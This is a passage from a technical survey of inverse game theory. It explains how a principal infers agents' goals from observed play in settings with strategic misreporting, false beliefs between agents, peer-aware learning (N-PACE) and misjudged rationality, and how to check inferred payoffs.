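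This defence works only if an agent that imitates another type has to keep doing so. A poacher who acted like type B during the tests and then raided area 1 would still profit, at least until the rangers noticed and changed their patrols. The defence is also hard to compute when there are many types. Gan and colleagues prove that, with k types, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/k of the best possible result unless P = NP. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of types is fixed, or for any number of types if the principal may randomise between the treatments on each type's menu and must make honesty every type's best choice. The best menu of this kind is never worse for the principal than the best single commitment for all types, because the principal can always offer every type the same treatment.

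Deception doesn't always hurt the principal. Suppose one of the two firms that always cut their prices commits first, and its rival pretends that it earns 5.1 instead of 3 when both keep prices high. The first firm's best commitment is then to keep its prices high about 91% of the time. If the rival maintains the pretence by keeping its own prices high, the first firm earns about 3.2 and the rival about 2.7, whereas each would earn 1 under honest play. Gan and colleagues make the same point with a prisoner's dilemma.

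### Agents that misjudge one another

Methods that look for an equilibrium usually assume that the agents know one another's goals, even though the principal does not. The two firms with marginal profits of 10 − 2x₁ − x₂ and 10 − x₁ − 3x₂ sell 4 and 2 units in equilibrium. If firm 1 wrongly believes that firm 2's marginal profit is 7.5 − x₁ − 3x₂, it calculates that it should sell 4.5 units, expecting firm 2 to sell 1. Firm 2 knows both formulas, assumes that firm 1 does too, and sells 2.

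A principal that sees sales of 4.5 and 2 and knows everything except the two constants will infer constants of 11 and 10.5 if it assumes these sales are an equilibrium. Both inferred values are wrong, although only one firm held a false belief.

*What Do Agents Think One Another Want?* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) calls this level-1 inference. In the paper's level-2 method, each agent has its own version of the game, which combines its real goal with its guesses about the others' goals. The agent computes an equilibrium of that version and plays its own part in it. The principal then looks for the versions whose combined play comes closest to what it observed.

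The level-2 model makes the estimation problem much larger, since ten agents have 100 goals and guesses to estimate instead of ten goals. In the example, the principal has two observed quantities and four unknown constants, so it cannot tell whether firm 1 has a false belief or a different goal. The level-2 model includes every level-1 explanation as a special case, so its best solution always fits at least as well. A better fit is therefore evidence of false beliefs only if it carries over to new data. Khan and colleagues also prove that the fitting problem is non-convex even in simple games, so a solver may stop at a wrong answer.

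In one test of both methods, two simulated cars want to drive in the middle of the same lane, 1 metre from the edge of the road. Each car is wrong about where the other wants to go, so they block each other for a while before the second car changes lanes. Early on, both methods estimated that the cars wanted to be about 2 metres from the edge, on the line between the lanes, which is an error of half a lane. Both methods found the right targets once the lane change was under way.

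Level-1 inference ended with the right goals but could not explain the deadlock. The level-2 method correctly recovered the second car's false belief about the first car. It recovered only the general direction of the first car's false belief, because the cars had moved apart and the belief no longer affected how they drove.

Mistakes of this kind often fade with experience. If the two firms see each other's sales and keep adjusting their own, they return to 4 and 2. A principal should therefore distrust an estimated goal that drifts while the agents are still learning how the others behave, and give more weight to their later behaviour.

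### Agents that are still learning about each other

The same problem arises when the agents themselves infer one another's goals as they act. A common shortcut is to treat the other agent as an expert that already knows everyone's goals. If firm 2 does this, it infers the constant that would make a fully informed firm 1 sell 4.5 units, which is 10.83. If it instead accounts for firm 1's current belief of 7.5, it gets the true value of 10.

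Soltanian and Zhang (2026), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, build this correction into an algorithm called N-PACE. Each agent estimates the other's goal and what the other has probably learned about its own goal. After each step, it compares the other's action with the one these estimates predict, then updates both estimates. For games in which each agent's actions depend linearly on its own goal, they prove that the estimates converge if the updates are small enough and the actions keep providing information. With the expert shortcut, the estimates may fail to converge no matter how small the updates are.

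In one simulation, two agents shared the controls of a landing craft. One knew only the horizontal position of the landing site and the other only the vertical position. With the expert shortcut, their estimates overshot badly and the craft landed in the wrong place. N-PACE brought it much closer to the site. In another simulation, two cars met at an intersection 300 times, neither knowing how aggressive the other was. They collided 13 times with the shortcut, four times with N-PACE, and never when each knew the other's goal.

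N-PACE requires knowledge of how the other agent learns and of that agent's initial beliefs. In a lane-merging test, it still converged when the assumed initial beliefs were wrong by up to 70%, but larger errors could make it diverge. The requirement is a serious limitation when the other agent is a person, because how people learn isn't known in advance.

Soltanian and Zhang also had each car accept a somewhat worse manoeuvre if it made its own goal clearer to the other car. With enough weight on this signalling, the cars had no collisions in 300 runs and crossed faster than with plain N-PACE, but they accelerated and braked harder. A principal that did not know the cars were signalling could wrongly infer that they preferred to drive this way.

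### Assuming the wrong degree of rationality

Quantal response can reveal more about agents' goals than perfect play does, but the principal has to know how noisy the choices are. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much this matters with an example of two hunters. Each gets 3 if both hunt the stag, 1 if both hunt hares, and 0 if they choose differently. The first hunter's noise μ is 2 and the second's is 1. In equilibrium, the first hunts the stag 78% of the time and the second 89%.

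Suppose the principal sees these frequencies and knows that both hunters have the same payoffs. Let s be a hunter's gain from choosing the stag when the other does too, and h the gain from choosing hares when the other does. The logit rule gives

0.89 s − 0.11 h = 1.27 μ₁,
0.78 s − 0.22 h = 2.09 μ₂,

where 1.27 and 2.09 are the logarithms of the odds that each hunter chooses the stag. Freihaut and Ramponi solve these equations with the correct noise levels. The table adds the solutions for some incorrect ones.

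| Assumed μ₁ | Assumed μ₂ | s | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 (correct) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 2.5 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | −7.9 |

Halving both noise levels only halves the utilities. But if the principal misjudges one hunter's noise level relative to the other's, it infers a different game. A negative h means the stag is the better choice even when the other hunter goes after hares, so the principal would conclude that the two could never settle on hares. A 10% error in one noise level is enough to cause this mistake.

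The hunters seldom choose hares, so h is also sensitive to errors in the frequencies. If the principal recorded 77% instead of 78% for the first hunter, it would get an h of about 0. A longer record would correct that error but not the noise levels.

### Payoffs that fit and still mislead

Even when the model of behaviour is right, payoffs that fit the data can describe a very different game from the real one. Freihaut and Ramponi show this with two hunters who always choose the stag. These observations show only that neither hunter would gain by being the only one to switch to hares. They don't constrain the payoffs in any other case, and the following table fits them perfectly. The first number in each cell is the first hunter's payoff.

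| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: hares |
|---|---|---|
| First hunter: stag | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| First hunter: hares | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

In this inferred game, it is an equilibrium for one hunter to hunt the stag and the other to hunt hares. In the real game, with the earlier payoffs of 3, 1 and 0, both would then get nothing, and the one hunting hares could gain 3 by switching to the stag. Both hunting hares is an equilibrium of the real game but not of the inferred one.

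A principal that used the inferred payoffs to train new agents or plan a policy could therefore reach an outcome that nobody wants. Barbara and colleagues cite this result when they warn that equilibria of inferred payoffs can do arbitrarily badly in the real game. The danger is smaller with a single agent, because all optimal choices under a given reward are worth the same to it, whereas different equilibria of a game can have very different values.

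Freihaut and Ramponi propose judging inferred payoffs by the Nash gap. This is how much any agent could gain in the real game by departing alone from the play that the inferred payoffs recommend. For the mismatched hunters, the gap is 3. The measure is useful in simulations, where the researcher knows the real payoffs, but a principal in the field can only recommend the play and see whether anyone departs from it.

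Their remedy is to assume quantal response, which they say leaves only one possible equilibrium. That holds if choices are noisy enough. But if μ is 0.2 for both hunters, they almost always hunt the stag in one equilibrium and hunt hares more than 99% of the time in another. A principal that relies on quantal response should therefore check for other equilibria.

### How to check an inferred goal

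The most direct check is to predict the response to a query that was not used in the fitting. For example, if the manager prepares the books 88% of the time when the auditor always audits, the advantage of preparing could be 1 with a μ of 0.5, 2 with a μ of 1, or 4 with a μ of 2. These explanations fit equally well but predict different responses to a payment.

| Assumed μ | Inferred advantage of preparing | Prepares if paid 1 more to prepare | Prepares if paid 2 to leave the books sloppy |
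|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 98% | 12% |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 92% | 73% |

The payment for sloppy books is a much better test because the explanations' predictions differ more under it. To distinguish μ = 1 from μ = 2 with a 5% chance of error either way, the principal needs about 45 rounds with that payment and about 760 with the other.

Once the principal has used a response to choose μ, they can't also use it to test the model. If the manager prepares half the time when paid 2 for sloppy books, the principal can choose a μ of 1 and predict that a payment of 4 will lower the rate to 12%. If the rate is instead 30%, no value of μ will make the logit rule fit both responses, and the principal needs a different model of how the manager chooses.

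Repeating the queries in another order shows whether the agent is responding to its history, because an agent without memory would give the same answers in either order. The manager in the earlier example prepares when the average audit rate so far is at least 60%. Suppose the principal tries a rate of 50% and then 70%, for 100 rounds each. The average stays below 60% until the last round, so the manager leaves the books sloppy almost throughout, and the principal concludes that even 70% is too low. If the principal starts with 70% instead, the average never falls below 60%, so the manager always prepares, and the principal concludes that 50% is enough.

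A follower that pretends consistently passes both of these tests, because it answers every query as its invented payoffs require. A principal can also look for errors by observing an agent in two different groups. According to *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), it can then discard any reward that explains the agent's behaviour in only one of them. Three agents who play in pairs, for example, provide up to three equilibria instead of one. If the groups affect the agent's situation differently enough, and its choices follow quantal response, the remaining rewards differ only by amounts that do not depend on its action.

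When several goals pass every check, the principal should report all of them. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) does this for two-player games with several stages under quantal response, returning a set of rewards when the data do not identify a single one. The set should also allow for uncertainty about the behaviour model. In the stag hunt, a principal that knows the second hunter's noise, but knows only that the first's is between 1.8 and 2.2, should report that s lies between 2.5 and 3.5 and h between −0.8 and 2.8. It can then be sure that hunting the stag together is an equilibrium for perfectly rational hunters, but it cannot tell whether hunting hares together is also one. It would need another query before relying on an answer to the second question.
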